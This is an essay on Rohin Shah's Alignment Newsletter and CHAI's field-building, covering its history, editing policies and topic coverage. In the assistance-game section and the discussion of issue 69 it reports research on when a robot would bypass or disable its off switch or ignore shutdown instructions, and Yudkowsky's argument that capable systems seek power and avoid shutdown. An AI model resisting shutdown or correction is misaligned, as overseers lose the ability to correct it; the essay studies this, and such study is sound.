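# The Alignment Newsletter and CHAI's outreach: how they shaped early AI alignment research, and how to measure it

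## What CHAI and the Alignment Newsletter were

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication in which Rohin Shah and a few helpers summarised new research on AI alignment and gave their opinions on it. It ran from April 2018 to July 2022, weekly for most of that time. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Shah started the newsletter as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. CHAI also published an annotated reading list and took research interns. All of this was field-building, which is work that enlarges or informs a research field, as distinct from doing the research.

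### The field around 2016 to 2018

Alignment was a very small field when these projects began. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah guessed that there were 100 to 200 researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy combined. He was trying to work out who his subscribers were and did no count. A reader replied with a rough estimate, based on a survey of effective altruists (members of a movement concerned with doing the most good with money and careers), that about 1,000 people were considering a career in the field. Shah thought the number trying to enter was closer to 100 or 200, though he allowed that there might be a large group he never met.

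A handful of organisations did much of the alignment research. In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk from his sixth year as a PhD student, Shah sorted them by the problem they worked on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how intelligence works in principle. One of its main programmes, embedded agency, studied agents as part of the world they act on, whereas the standard mathematics treats the two as separate. CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a smaller organisation called Ought worked on what Shah called the specification problem, which is that engineers train AI systems as if they had a perfect description of the behaviour they want, but they never have one.

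Newcomers had trouble finding what these groups had written. Much of the work appeared as blog posts, which were hard to find through Google Scholar, and the volume grew sharply after the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, opened in 2018. Shah found his reading through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a preprint filter called Arxiv Sanity, and by 2019 he thought the last two were getting worse. One reader commented under the retrospective that without the newsletter "I don't know how I would find all the new relevant papers and posts". Rosie Campbell, then on CHAI's staff, made a similar point about AI in general in *Ai Newsletters* (2018), a blog post recommending Shah's newsletter among others. All three either worked at CHAI or already read the newsletter, so they are the people most likely to have noticed the problem.

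Newcomers also needed help judging the papers they found. Shah pointed out that people who write up research usually believe in it, which tilts the literature towards optimism, and that an outsider's opinion helps readers put the work in context. The research agendas also rested on disputed forecasts, such as whether more computing power alone would turn current methods into very powerful systems. An agenda that made sense under one forecast could be pointless under another. An experienced colleague could explain this in an afternoon, but many people trying to enter the field had no such colleague.

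### CHAI and the assistance game

CHAI dates both its launch and its founding grant to 29 August 2016. The grant came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker, which recommended $5,555,550 over five years. Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the centre with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, among them Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. He already had other research funding, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but Open Philanthropy (2016) understood that he would not announce a new centre without substantially more.

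Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding CHAI had as much to do with building a field as with any particular result. It expected CHAI to influence the field by making it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider careers in it, so that more of them would work on it than if CHAI did not exist. The forecast it recorded with the grant was more modest. Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good. Both conditions could be met even if CHAI brought no additional people into the field.

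*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Good Ventures, 2019) lists a $200,000 supplement for graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its main support with a five-year grant, which was $11,955,246 after a revision in April 2024. The three grants total about $17.7 million.

CHAI's best-known idea was the assistance game. At the launch, Russell said that having designers specify a robot's values would probably be a disaster. Instead, "the robots will observe and learn from people", as Popular Science quoted him in *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had formalized this idea shortly before. It defines a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences.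 The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Since both players gain when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to pay attention, so nobody has to program either behaviour in separately.

The clearest illustration is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gives a robot three options. It can carry out its plan immediately, bypassing the human; propose the plan and wait, so the human can switch it off; or switch itself off, for a payoff of zero.

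Some invented numbers show how the choice comes out. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly will let the good plan run and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. For any set of beliefs, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

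E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is what the plan is worth to the human and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. With a human who always judges correctly this is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some chance both to the plan's being good and to its being bad. The human's hand on the switch carries information that the robot lacks.

The result depends on the human judging well. If the human errs a fraction q of the time, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10q, which is less than the 2 from acting at once when q exceeds 40%. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10q from waiting, so it will bypass the switch if the human errs more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more careful model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's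 uncertainty and the human's reliability. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

In his talk, Shah acknowledged that assistance games take a great deal of computation and need a good model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, which the social sciences have found very hard to supply. Still, the idea gave CHAI a definite view of what the alignment problem was. Anyone assessing CHAI's outreach therefore has to ask whether the reading list and the newsletter spread that view in particular or informed people about the field as a whole.

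### Shah and the three channels

Shah began his PhD in 2014 in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to CHAI's profile *Rohin Shah*, he moved to the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He finished in 2020 and went to DeepMind. In December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

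The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar where someone suggested that members take turns circulating new papers. Shah already collected and summarised papers for himself, so he took on the whole job. He ran the newsletter inside CHAI for just under two months, then opened it to the public. Each issue paired summaries with signed opinions. Within a year, the newsletter had several times as many subscribers as Shah thought there were researchers in the field.

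The annotated bibliography was older than the newsletter. Issa Rice, in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, dates it to about December 2016, a few months after CHAI opened. Because it was a list of recommended reading with comments, it suited newcomers better than the newsletter, which suited readers who wanted to keep up with the field.

CHAI's internship reached far fewer people than the newsletter but involved them much more closely. It brought aspiring researchers into the group for a limited period to do research alongside its members.

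The newsletter was only partly a CHAI product. Rice could not tell from the 2018 announcement whether CHAI was officially producing it. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) says that the centre "incubated" the project in 2018, and that by September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, with payment on offer, and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt. Shah was writing it as a DeepMind employee from at least the spring of 2021. Any influence it had is partly due to him and his co-writers, regardless of who employed them.

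### Timeline

Most of the dates up to April 2018 come from Timelines. Shah's index, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), ends at issue 173, and Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates the audio version of that issue to 21 July 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues publish the assistance game |
| August 2016 | CHAI launches with the Open Philanthropy grant |
| November 2016 | *The Off-Switch Game* appears |
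| About December 2016 | CHAI publishes its annotated bibliography |
| May 2017 | CHAI holds its first annual workshop |
| 2017 | Shah moves from program synthesis to CHAI |
| 9 April 2018 | Shah sends the first public issue of the newsletter |
| September 2019 | CHAI reports eight active summarisers and a new publisher |
| 2020 | Shah finishes his PhD |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy renews CHAI's main grant for five years |
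| July 2022 | Issue 173, the last, follows an issue that opened with an apology for a long hiatus |
| December 2025 | Shah is head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |

### What "influential" can mean

Calling the newsletter or CHAI's outreach influential can mean that people encountered it, that they found it useful, that it changed their view of the open problems, or that it changed what they worked on.

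Exposure is the easiest to establish. Subscriber lists, opened emails and page visits are all evidence of it, provided we can tell how many of the readers were alignment researchers. Shah was making a claim about exposure when he wrote in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter. But subscribing was free, and he also suspected that most people did not read a whole issue.

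Showing that the newsletter was useful requires asking a sample of readers, preferably including some who stopped reading, or finding evidence of use, such as someone building on a paper they found through the newsletter. Several people who commented on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* spoke warmly of the newsletter. One of them, a second-year college student, valued the regular reassurance and inspiration, even in weeks with time only to skim. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether the student came to see any research problem differently. Shah also raised the possibility that summaries might give some readers the illusion of understanding. Those readers would sincerely report that the newsletter was useful.

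Showing that the newsletter changed readers' views requires evidence of those views before and after they read it, or a comparison with similar people who did not read it. Agreement with Shah is weak evidence, because readers may have agreed with him already or formed the same opinion from the same papers. His own best example is evidence against a change. The "big" idea he thought he had repeated most was his opposition to what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, the account of AI risk associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. After a year of issues, he found that paradigm still quite prevalent among researchers. This is only his impression, but if he was right, a large share of the field had read his case against the paradigm without abandoning the paradigm.

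Careers and publications leave a public record, so a change of work is easy to see. Its cause is much harder to show, because one needs to know when a person decided, what else influenced them and what they would have done otherwise. A change of view doesn't show that someone will change their work, since people can revise their opinion of a problem and stay where their funding and skills are. It isn't always required either, since an intern who arrived at CHAI already convinced may have needed only an opening. People who apply for internships or subscribe to specialist newsletters are also more likely than others to enter the field whatever happens to them next. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people observed chose themselves for reasons linked to the outcome. Shah, for example, left program synthesis for alignment in 2017, before the Alignment Newsletter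 existed. Had he changed his mind two years later, he would probably have been a subscriber by then, and his move would have looked like a result of the newsletter.

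## How each issue of the newsletter was produced

The newsletter started as a way to save CHAI's researchers time. When Shah took on the job of circulating new papers, he added a short summary to each link and told his colleagues in what circumstances they should read the full paper.

### The trial inside CHAI

Shah sent five of these emails within CHAI before the public launch. By the fourth he was finding more than he could summarise, so he started including some links without summaries. He also sorted the items into more categories. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he explained why he hadn't gone public immediately. He thought people have a limited willingness to try new things, and that every failed project uses some of it up. If two to five alignment newsletters had already started and failed, people would have expected his to fail too and would not have subscribed.

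For the same reason, he resolved to keep going for at least six months, as long as most other people found the newsletter valuable. The resolution was meant to carry him through a loss of motivation. By April 2019 he had replaced it with a rolling commitment to keep publishing for three months after deciding to stop. He admitted that he couldn't point to any benefit from the policy. He had made the original promise only to himself, so it can't have persuaded anyone to subscribe, though it may have kept issues coming while people were deciding whether the newsletter would last.

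The first public issue went to Shah's own address and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. He announced the newsletter the same day on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI risk. He later added public versions of the five internal emails to the archive.

### Finding papers and entering them in the database

Shah began each issue with whatever appeared in his feeds. Arxiv Sanity had been his main source of academic papers. When it and Twitter got worse, he thought he might summarise papers that interested him, regardless of their age, if he couldn't find a replacement.

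Shah also drew on other newsletters, especially for policy. In the first public issue, three of the four items under AI strategy and policy have a note referring readers to *Import AI*, another AI newsletter. So for some topics, another editor had already narrowed down the material Shah chose from.

Shah picked the work he thought alignment researchers could use and entered it in a spreadsheet. Before the first public issue, he had built a private version of the spreadsheet to replace a long Google document of his reading notes, and had written a script that turned its entries into an email. He wanted people to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and "incidentally" sent out a weekly list of changes to it.

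The script also stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if it didn't recognise the summariser's name. Because Shah had written it himself, he could adapt it easily. When a second writer joined, he added a column for the summariser's name and changed a few lines of code. Later he added a tag that inserted links to earlier entries, after copying those links by hand for a long time. The script could also produce two versions of an issue from the same entries, one for CHAI and one for the public.

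Almost all of the work on each issue was reading and writing. Somebody still had to run the script, send the draft to proofreaders, correct the typos and update the database. Shah (2019), in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, estimated that these tasks took about half an hour per issue.

Later issues built on the layout of the first public issue, which opened with highlights, the items Shah most wanted alignment researchers to know about. It then covered technical alignment work, sorted by research area, followed by near-term concerns, strategy and policy, advances in AI capabilities, and news. Many entries had only a title and the authors' names.

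The public database contained everything from the newsletter, plus a few other papers. Shah suggested that researchers search it when they came across an interesting paper, and read his summary before deciding whether to read the original. He also recommended it for literature reviews and for tracking down ideas that had appeared only in blog posts. He used it a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of something. He expected it to be more useful to him than to others, because he had chosen the categories and had read far more than most researchers.

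### Keeping the summary apart from the opinion

Shah limited summaries to statements he thought the authors would agree with, and put his own views in the opinion. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if one was central to the work, he kept it in the summary and typically stated his disagreement in the opinion. He often showed authors the text before publishing, and they were generally happy with it apart from a few specific points.

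This rule protected authors from misrepresentation, but it could also make their papers look slightly better than they were. If a summary dropped a paper's weaker claims, a reader who saw only the summary could not tell that they were missing.

Issue 171, from January 2022, shows the separation working well. Its first item was a debate between Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had written for the newsletter, and Yudkowsky, who was very pessimistic about avoiding an AI catastrophe. Shah first set out Yudkowsky's argument:

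1. AI will keep improving until it either destroys the world or gives someone the means to stop others from building an AI that would.
2. Either outcome requires a system that can make extremely effective plans, foreseeing obstacles and finding ways round them.
3. Developers select systems for impressive results, which doesn't control what the plans are aimed at, and most goals give a system reason to seek power and avoid being shut down.
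4. None of the proposed remedies prevents this.

Shah then summarised Ngo's replies and Yudkowsky's answers to them. He left his own reasons for being more optimistic to the opinion, which let readers follow Yudkowsky's case separately from Shah's objections. In the opinion, he agreed that planning of this kind was a major source of danger, but he thought that partial safeguards might hold for long enough, that an AI's goals might turn out acceptable without much special effort, and that people would coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest projects.

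Shah thought the opinions, his outsider's check on authors' optimism, were probably the newsletter's most important feature. He noticed that this check failed for his own research and saw no easy fix. In the first issue, he recommended a paper that applied program synthesis, his old field, and warned readers that he was biased. In 2021 he summarised a paper he had co-written, said so, and gave no opinion. A less obvious form of this problem arose when he moved to DeepMind. The last issue highlighted two DeepMind papers, so he was giving an outsider's view of his colleagues' work. By then, issues carried a notice that the views were his own and not DeepMind's.

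### Leaving out strong criticism

Shah decided before the launch that the public newsletter would not strongly criticise any particular piece of research. He kept any harsh comments in the version for CHAI and removed them from the public one.

His main reason was that his criticisms were often too strong or based on a misunderstanding. When he had a bad impression of a paper or a research agenda, he predicted with about 90% probability that talking to the authors would improve his impression. Authors usually understand the case for their approach better than they manage to explain it on paper, so he expected that anyone who summarised other people's research would find the same. He also worried that many readers might adopt his verdicts and then treat their agreement with one another as evidence, and he didn't want to alienate people.

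The 90% figure is Shah's estimate from experience. An opinion can improve from "worthless" to "probably not worth pursuing", in which case most of the original criticism still applies. Authors can also be persuasive in conversation for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. The figure is therefore a good reason to talk to authors before criticising them in public, but a weaker reason to leave the criticism out afterwards.

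Shah himself saw drawbacks to the policy. Because he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or leave a wrong impression. The policy also suppressed disagreement, which he regarded as one of the main ways a field makes progress. He thought the second drawback was acceptable because he could still disagree on the Alignment Forum, in private messages, in person or in the CHAI version. He also suspected that a newsletter full of arguments would attract more readers than one of dry summaries, but didn't know whether that would be good.

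A reader commenting on the retrospective thought the policy sensible for a newsletter, but said it also made correcting anything less urgent, because there were no strong negative opinions. This may partly explain why Shah received comments on the content only about once every three or four weeks, apart from those of one colleague at CHAI.

The policy also undermined the purpose of the opinions, which was to correct authors' optimism, because Shah held back his largest corrections. He did publish milder disagreements. In the first issue, for example, he wrote that a post by Stuart Armstrong seemed to misunderstand what Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, meant by "corrigibility", roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. But when the public version had only faint praise for a paper, or no opinion, readers couldn't tell whether Shah had no objections or had shared his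 objections only with CHAI. The public opinions therefore probably make his views seem kinder than they were.

### From advertising papers to explaining them

At first, Shah mainly wanted his summaries to help researchers decide what to read. By 2021 he was calling such summaries "advertisements", which describe the problem and the results without really explaining how the authors got from one to the other. In an "explanation", he also gave the central idea, defined the jargon and added examples, so that readers could learn the paper's ideas without opening it.

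The first issue contains a clear advertisement for a blog post by Matthew Rahtz about the lessons he learned while reproducing a paper on deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI systems by trial and error. Shah wrote that many of the post's points were hard to summarise, and listed a few. In his opinion, people who did this kind of research regularly probably wouldn't learn much, but everyone else should read the post to find out what the work was really like.

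Issue 173, four years later, has a full explanation of a DeepMind paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues on how best to spend a fixed amount of computing power on training a language model. Developers can use it for a larger model, meaning one with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), or for more training text. The computing power needed, C, is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Shah wrote the best choice of each as a power of C:

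parameters ∝ C^a, text ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1.

The exponents have to sum to 1 because the two quantities must multiply to C. He then described his favorite method of estimating a. The researchers fix C, train models of several sizes, plot each model's final error against its size and fit a curve. The lowest point of the curve gives the best size for that amount of computing power. Repeating this for other values of C shows how the best size grows with C. This method gave a = 0.49, and two others gave 0.5 and 0.46.

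With a = 0.5, using ten times the computing power well requires a model about 3.2 times as large (10^0.5) and 3.2 times as much text. An earlier paper had estimated a at 0.74, which implies a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Existing models were therefore too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of measures.

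Shah told readers where to skip ahead if they didn't want the mathematics. In the opinion that followed, he discussed what the result meant for forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive, a question alignment researchers cared about more than the best size for a language model. Someone who read the whole item could repeat the calculation and use it in an argument without seeing the paper.

Shah wrote in 2019 that he didn't know exactly why his summaries had grown. He regretted not studying newsletters such as *Import AI* before he started, because he might have learned the value of opinions and detailed summaries sooner. He eventually gave some topics an entire issue. His index includes one on "biological anchors", a way of forecasting AI by comparing it with the brain, and another on Cartesian frames, a mathematical description of how an agent relates to its environment.

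Longer explanations made the newsletter more useful to people with little time, but they also made mistakes more harmful. A misleading advertisement for a paper leads the reader to waste an hour on the wrong paper or miss a good one, whereas a wrong explanation leaves the reader with a false belief about the research and less reason to check the original.

### Who did the work, and how long it took

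Shah wrote the early issues alone. In September 2018 Ngo volunteered to summarise papers on various topics, and Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. By April 2019, an issue took 15 to 20 hours in total, of which Shah worked about 15 and Ngo and Hendrycks together worked two to five. Their help didn't reduce Shah's workload, because the issues had become more detailed.

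Shah estimated that he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, which is consistent with 52 issues at 15 hours each, or 780 hours. He would have spent many of those hours reading and summarising papers anyway. The newsletter initially added four or five hours a week, rising to eight to ten as he became less keen to read so many papers. He estimated that the extra time for the whole year was 300 to 400 hours, comparable to what he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including writing the papers and giving the talks.

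By August 2019 Shah couldn't keep up. He was publishing only every other week and had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to include. He had come to see other work as more important, and the field was also producing more. He advertised for a publisher to spend one to three hours a week assembling issues and improving the design, and for people to write summaries and opinions. Writers had to be likely to produce at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month. Applicants filled in a form and wrote a trial summary and opinion, which he expected to take one to four hours in total.

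Shah also made the call because he hoped that more writers would bring a wider range of opinions. He had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and thought he had become worse at reading other people's posts from their own point of view. He expected to do worse than before at an ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to describe an opposing position so well that its supporters think one of them wrote the description. This was a serious weakness because his summaries were supposed to contain only what the authors would accept.

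When Shah published the call, he hadn't arranged any payment and worried that the paperwork might cancel out the time saved. By the time CHAI announced the larger team five weeks later, the newsletter could pay its writers and had standard procedures. Six new writers joined. The newsletter returned to a weekly schedule, Shah spent less time on it, and he found the new writers easier to train than he had expected.

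By April 2021, nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote only occasionally. Most of the recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped or slowed down. Shah had expected this and knew he would need to recruit again from time to time, but he chose not to because he now covered fewer papers and wanted a newsletter built around his own views. He considered the recruitment a success, and in terms of output it was. But as the recruits wrote less, the newsletter lost the wider range of opinions he had hoped for in 2019, and in 2021 it was again mostly his own work.

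Other people helped the newsletter reach audiences that the email didn't. Xiaohu Zhu offered to translate it into Mandarin, and by April 2019 Shah was copying the translations to the newsletter's main page in the hope that AI researchers in China would read them. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded the issues as a podcast. A directory page for the podcast lists 100 episodes, but such a round number may be a limit on the feed rather than the full count. These versions could also preserve errors, as in the podcast's notes for issue 173, which describe existing language models as "overtrained" where the web version correctly says "undertrained".

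### The end of the newsletter

The newsletter slowed down well before it stopped. Issue 145 came out on 9 April 2021, and the podcast of issue 171 is dated 23 January 2022. That makes 26 issues in 41 weeks, or roughly one every 11 days. The next issue came out more than five months later.

Shah opened issue 172, which reached the podcast on 5 July 2022, with an apology. He said he had been very busy and was also "a bit tired of writing" the newsletter. The issue contained no research summaries, only announcements whose deadlines hadn't passed: a survey about alignment resources, two competitions and a long list of jobs. Shah intended to start writing again but would not promise a weekly schedule.

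Issue 173, the last, followed about two weeks later in the usual format of highlights, summaries and opinions. In 2019 he had planned to keep publishing for three months after any decision to stop, but no such final run appeared. In his last statement to readers about the newsletter's future, he said he meant to continue.

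## Which research problems the newsletter selected

The newsletter covered a smaller share of the field in 2021 than in 2019, as Shah himself said. Readers can check his account of how he chose articles against the issues he sent out.

### How Shah chose articles

In April 2021 Shah told readers that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and so more selective. He now chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He was summarising fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, although the field was producing more. He thought other researchers would probably pick "quite a different set", especially of academic papers.

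He attributed the change to his views having settled. At the newsletter's first anniversary, he had worked on AI safety for only a year and a half, and his views seemed to change every couple of months. By 2021 he had a fairly firm framework and was working out its details. He warned that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field as a result, though he still thought it was a pretty good one.

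For the highlights, he asked whether it would be good for researchers to know about an item, which is a different question from whether the work is valuable. He wrote that a steady improvement in training AI systems from human feedback could matter a great deal to the world and still not be worth telling other alignment researchers about.

Shah had described two other gaps in 2019. The database contained nothing from before 2018, and he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. Agent foundations is mathematical work on reasoning and decision-making by idealised agents, done mainly at MIRI. The omissions therefore don't show how promising he thought the work was.

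The choice of writers also affected which topics the newsletter covered. The database has 55 entries on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make an AI system make mistakes. About 40 of the entries have summaries, and Hendrycks, who specialised in the subject, wrote 14 of those.

### Four issues compared

The table takes one issue from each year. It is a convenience sample, so it illustrates what readers saw and can't establish a trend.

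| Issue | Highlight | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | Among others, a report on a competition to attack and defend image classifiers | Adversarial examples |
| 62 (2019) | A paper on why adversarial examples exist, with six responses | What neural networks learn from data |
| 94 (2020) | John Wentworth's *Alignment as Translation* | How people can tell an AI system what they want |
| 148 (2021) | Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal's *Distributional Generalization* | How trained classifiers behave on new data |

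Three of these highlights came from mainstream machine learning. The paper in issue 62 illustrates why Shah thought such work belonged in an alignment newsletter. The researchers altered images so slightly that people noticed no difference but a classifier assigned them to another class. They then labelled each image with that class, so the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on these images nevertheless did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It must have learned patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right label. Shah accepted this explanation, which implies that an AI system can perform well for reasons its designers would never think of, and those reasons may stop holding when conditions change.

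Alignment Newsletter issue 148 has a similar theme. Its highlight covers more of a classifier's behaviour than its overall accuracy, starting with the example of a classifier trained on images in which 30% of the airplanes are mislabelled.

Readers could also see from the section headings what the field was taken to include. The first issue had separate sections for near-term concerns and for strategy and policy. Issue 94 had neither. After the highlight, it had three items on learning human intent and one each on agent foundations, groups of agents, forecasting, miscellaneous alignment work and reinforcement learning. Two of the three items on human intent were about a competition to train agents to find a diamond in Minecraft, using recordings of human players. Placing them under that heading presented a contest in efficient learning as alignment research. Issue 105, later the same year,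 had a policy section again, so comparing only issues 1 and 94 would wrongly suggest that the newsletter had dropped policy for good.

From issue 54 onwards, most titles in Shah's index name a main item, but a sample of twelve titles is too small to measure a change in topics. Among every tenth issue from 60 to 170, four of the first six titles concern AI systems that help people or learn what they want, and none of the last six do. If the sample starts at 61 instead, none of the first six titles concern such systems, and one of the last six does.

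A count of all 120 issue titles gives a firmer result. Four titles in issues 54 to 113 refer to large language models, chatbots or the effects of scale, while 13 in issues 114 to 173 refer to these or closely related subjects, such as pretraining and AI systems that write code. I classified the titles roughly, but the difference is large. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, appeared in 2020 and the whole field was turning to such models, so the increase needn't reflect a change in Shah's taste. Each title also names only one or two of the items in its issue.

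### The gap in agent foundations

Issue 94 is an example of the gap Shah described. Its only entry under agent foundations, Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, is also the only entry in the issue without a summary.

Shah still covered the area. Issue 105 highlighted an attempt to define optimisation and summarised a post on abstraction under the heading of agent foundations. Two long works by Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, each received a whole issue.

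Issue 127 was on the first of these, Cartesian frames. A frame lists the options open to an agent, A, and the possible states of its environment, E. Each pair of one option and one state produces a world:

A × E → W.

If a walker can take an umbrella or leave it, and the weather can be wet or dry, there are four possible worlds. We can also divide the same situation differently, for example by treating the walker's whole household as the agent, which moves the other members' choices from the environment's options (E) to the agent's (A). The issue presented the boundary between agent and environment as something to study in its own right, in line with MIRI's programme on embedded agency.

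Issue 163 covered the second, finite factored sets, which treats "agent" and "environment" as two of the many features that could be used to divide up the possible outcomes. It also offers a way to infer causes from observations without assuming that someone has already picked out the right features. Shah usually separated summary from opinion, but he combined them in this issue. He said he had taken more liberties than normal in interpreting the results, and that Garrabrant might not agree with him.

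The newsletter carefully introduced a few large frameworks in agent foundations but covered little of the continuing work on decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose. Readers probably got an unbalanced view of agent foundations as a result.

### Other issues on a single subject

Issue 121 explained biological anchors, a method for forecasting when AI could transform the economy. Forecasters use the brain as a reference point to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system. They then estimate when an organisation could afford that much, given falling prices and rising budgets. The forecast depends on the disputable assumption that this much computing power would be sufficient with methods something like the present ones.

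Issue 80 was about "safety by default", the view that AI will probably turn out well even without further work by longtermists, people who give priority to the distant future. It drew on conversations between the research group AI Impacts and optimistic researchers. These researchers found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities were relatively unlikely. They also expected that smaller failures would give warning and that ordinary machine learning researchers would then fix the problems.

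Shah was one of the people interviewed, so he gave unusual prominence in this issue to a position he held himself. Fourteen issues later, he summarised a post in which Asya Bergal of AI Impacts drew lessons from the conversations. One was that many of the arguments for optimism didn't rest on detailed technical reasoning. Shah agreed. His index lists 95 comments on issue 80, about three times as many as on anything else in the series.

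### Whether the newsletter favoured CHAI's agenda

Issue 69, a 2019 bonus issue on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, is the most likely to show favouritism. Rohin Shah wrote all of it while he was a PhD student at CHAI, which Russell had founded. He also summarised the 2016 papers on assistance games and the off-switch game. The database otherwise had little from those years, so CHAI's work was among the first older research added to it.

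In the book, Russell argues that AI researchers should stop building machines to achieve fixed objectives and follow the principles of the assistance game instead. Shah agreed with this change of approach and with much else, and spent his opinion on his disagreements:

- Russell expected powerful AI to require several conceptual breakthroughs, for instance in common sense and language. Shah thought that learning alone might be enough. In that case, training could produce a system with objectives of its own, a danger that he suspected did not arise on Russell's picture.
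- The book gave the impression that safety was simply a matter of having the AI optimise the right objective. Shah expected other problems, and pointed out that fellow students at CHAI were working on some of them.
- The model of human behaviour on which assistance games depend would, Shah thought, be extremely hard to get completely right. People might be able to correct its mistakes as they appeared, but it wasn't obvious to him that this would be enough.

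Shah also found a weakness in the off-switch game. The game ends as soon as the human decides whether to switch the robot off, but a real robot would have a future to consider. It might do better to disable the switch, do nothing harmful, and watch the human until it understood what it had done wrong. Shah didn't think this outcome was obviously bad, but it lacks the deference that the original result seems to imply.

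The issue also covered two critics. Ryan Carey showed that a robot with mistaken beliefs about human preferences may ignore an instruction to shut down. He argued that an off switch is a last resort, so it shouldn't depend on the robot's beliefs being correct. Yudkowsky objected that the robot's uncertainty runs out. Once it has learned all it can from people, their decisions give it no more information, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. From then on, it acts like a machine with a fixed objective.

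Shah replied that both objections depend on the robot being wrong about what people want. If its beliefs are sound, then by the time it has nothing left to learn, it should know that people don't want to be killed. Russell answered that the robot should never rule out any possibility completely, and should consider more complicated ones when simple ones fail to explain what people do. Shah thought that this could work in principle but that it might take too much computation, and he didn't see how it would handle preferences that change over time.

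Readers of issue 69 could therefore learn the main objections to CHAI's approach from a member of CHAI. Any bias is more likely to be in how much attention the newsletter gave that approach. Few other agendas got a bonus issue, and the titles of issues 60, 64 and 70 were also about agents that assist people or learn their preferences. After these 2019 issues, the subject appears in titles only occasionally.

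Titles don't show who wrote the papers, so a proper test would start from a list of research that somebody else had compiled. As an invented example, an independent review might list 40 papers by CHAI and 100 by other groups. If the newsletter summarised 32 of CHAI's papers and 50 of the others, the rates would be 80% and 50%. That difference would show that CHAI's papers were more likely to be included, but not why. As with the gap in agent foundations, the reason might simply be that Shah understood some work better, in this case his colleagues'.

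Shah was also sceptical of other people's central ideas. In a post highlighted in issue 94, Wentworth argued that the core of alignment is translating between human concepts and an AI system's. Shah liked this view but doubted that translation was the central problem. If bad translation were the main danger, he wrote, he would start with an undo button or an off switch. Those remedies are inadequate because the AI is optimising for something.

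### Shah's map of the field

Shah also surveyed the whole field twice in 2020, in a written review and a talk. These are better evidence than the newsletter of what he thought the open problems were, because he wasn't limited to what had come out that week.

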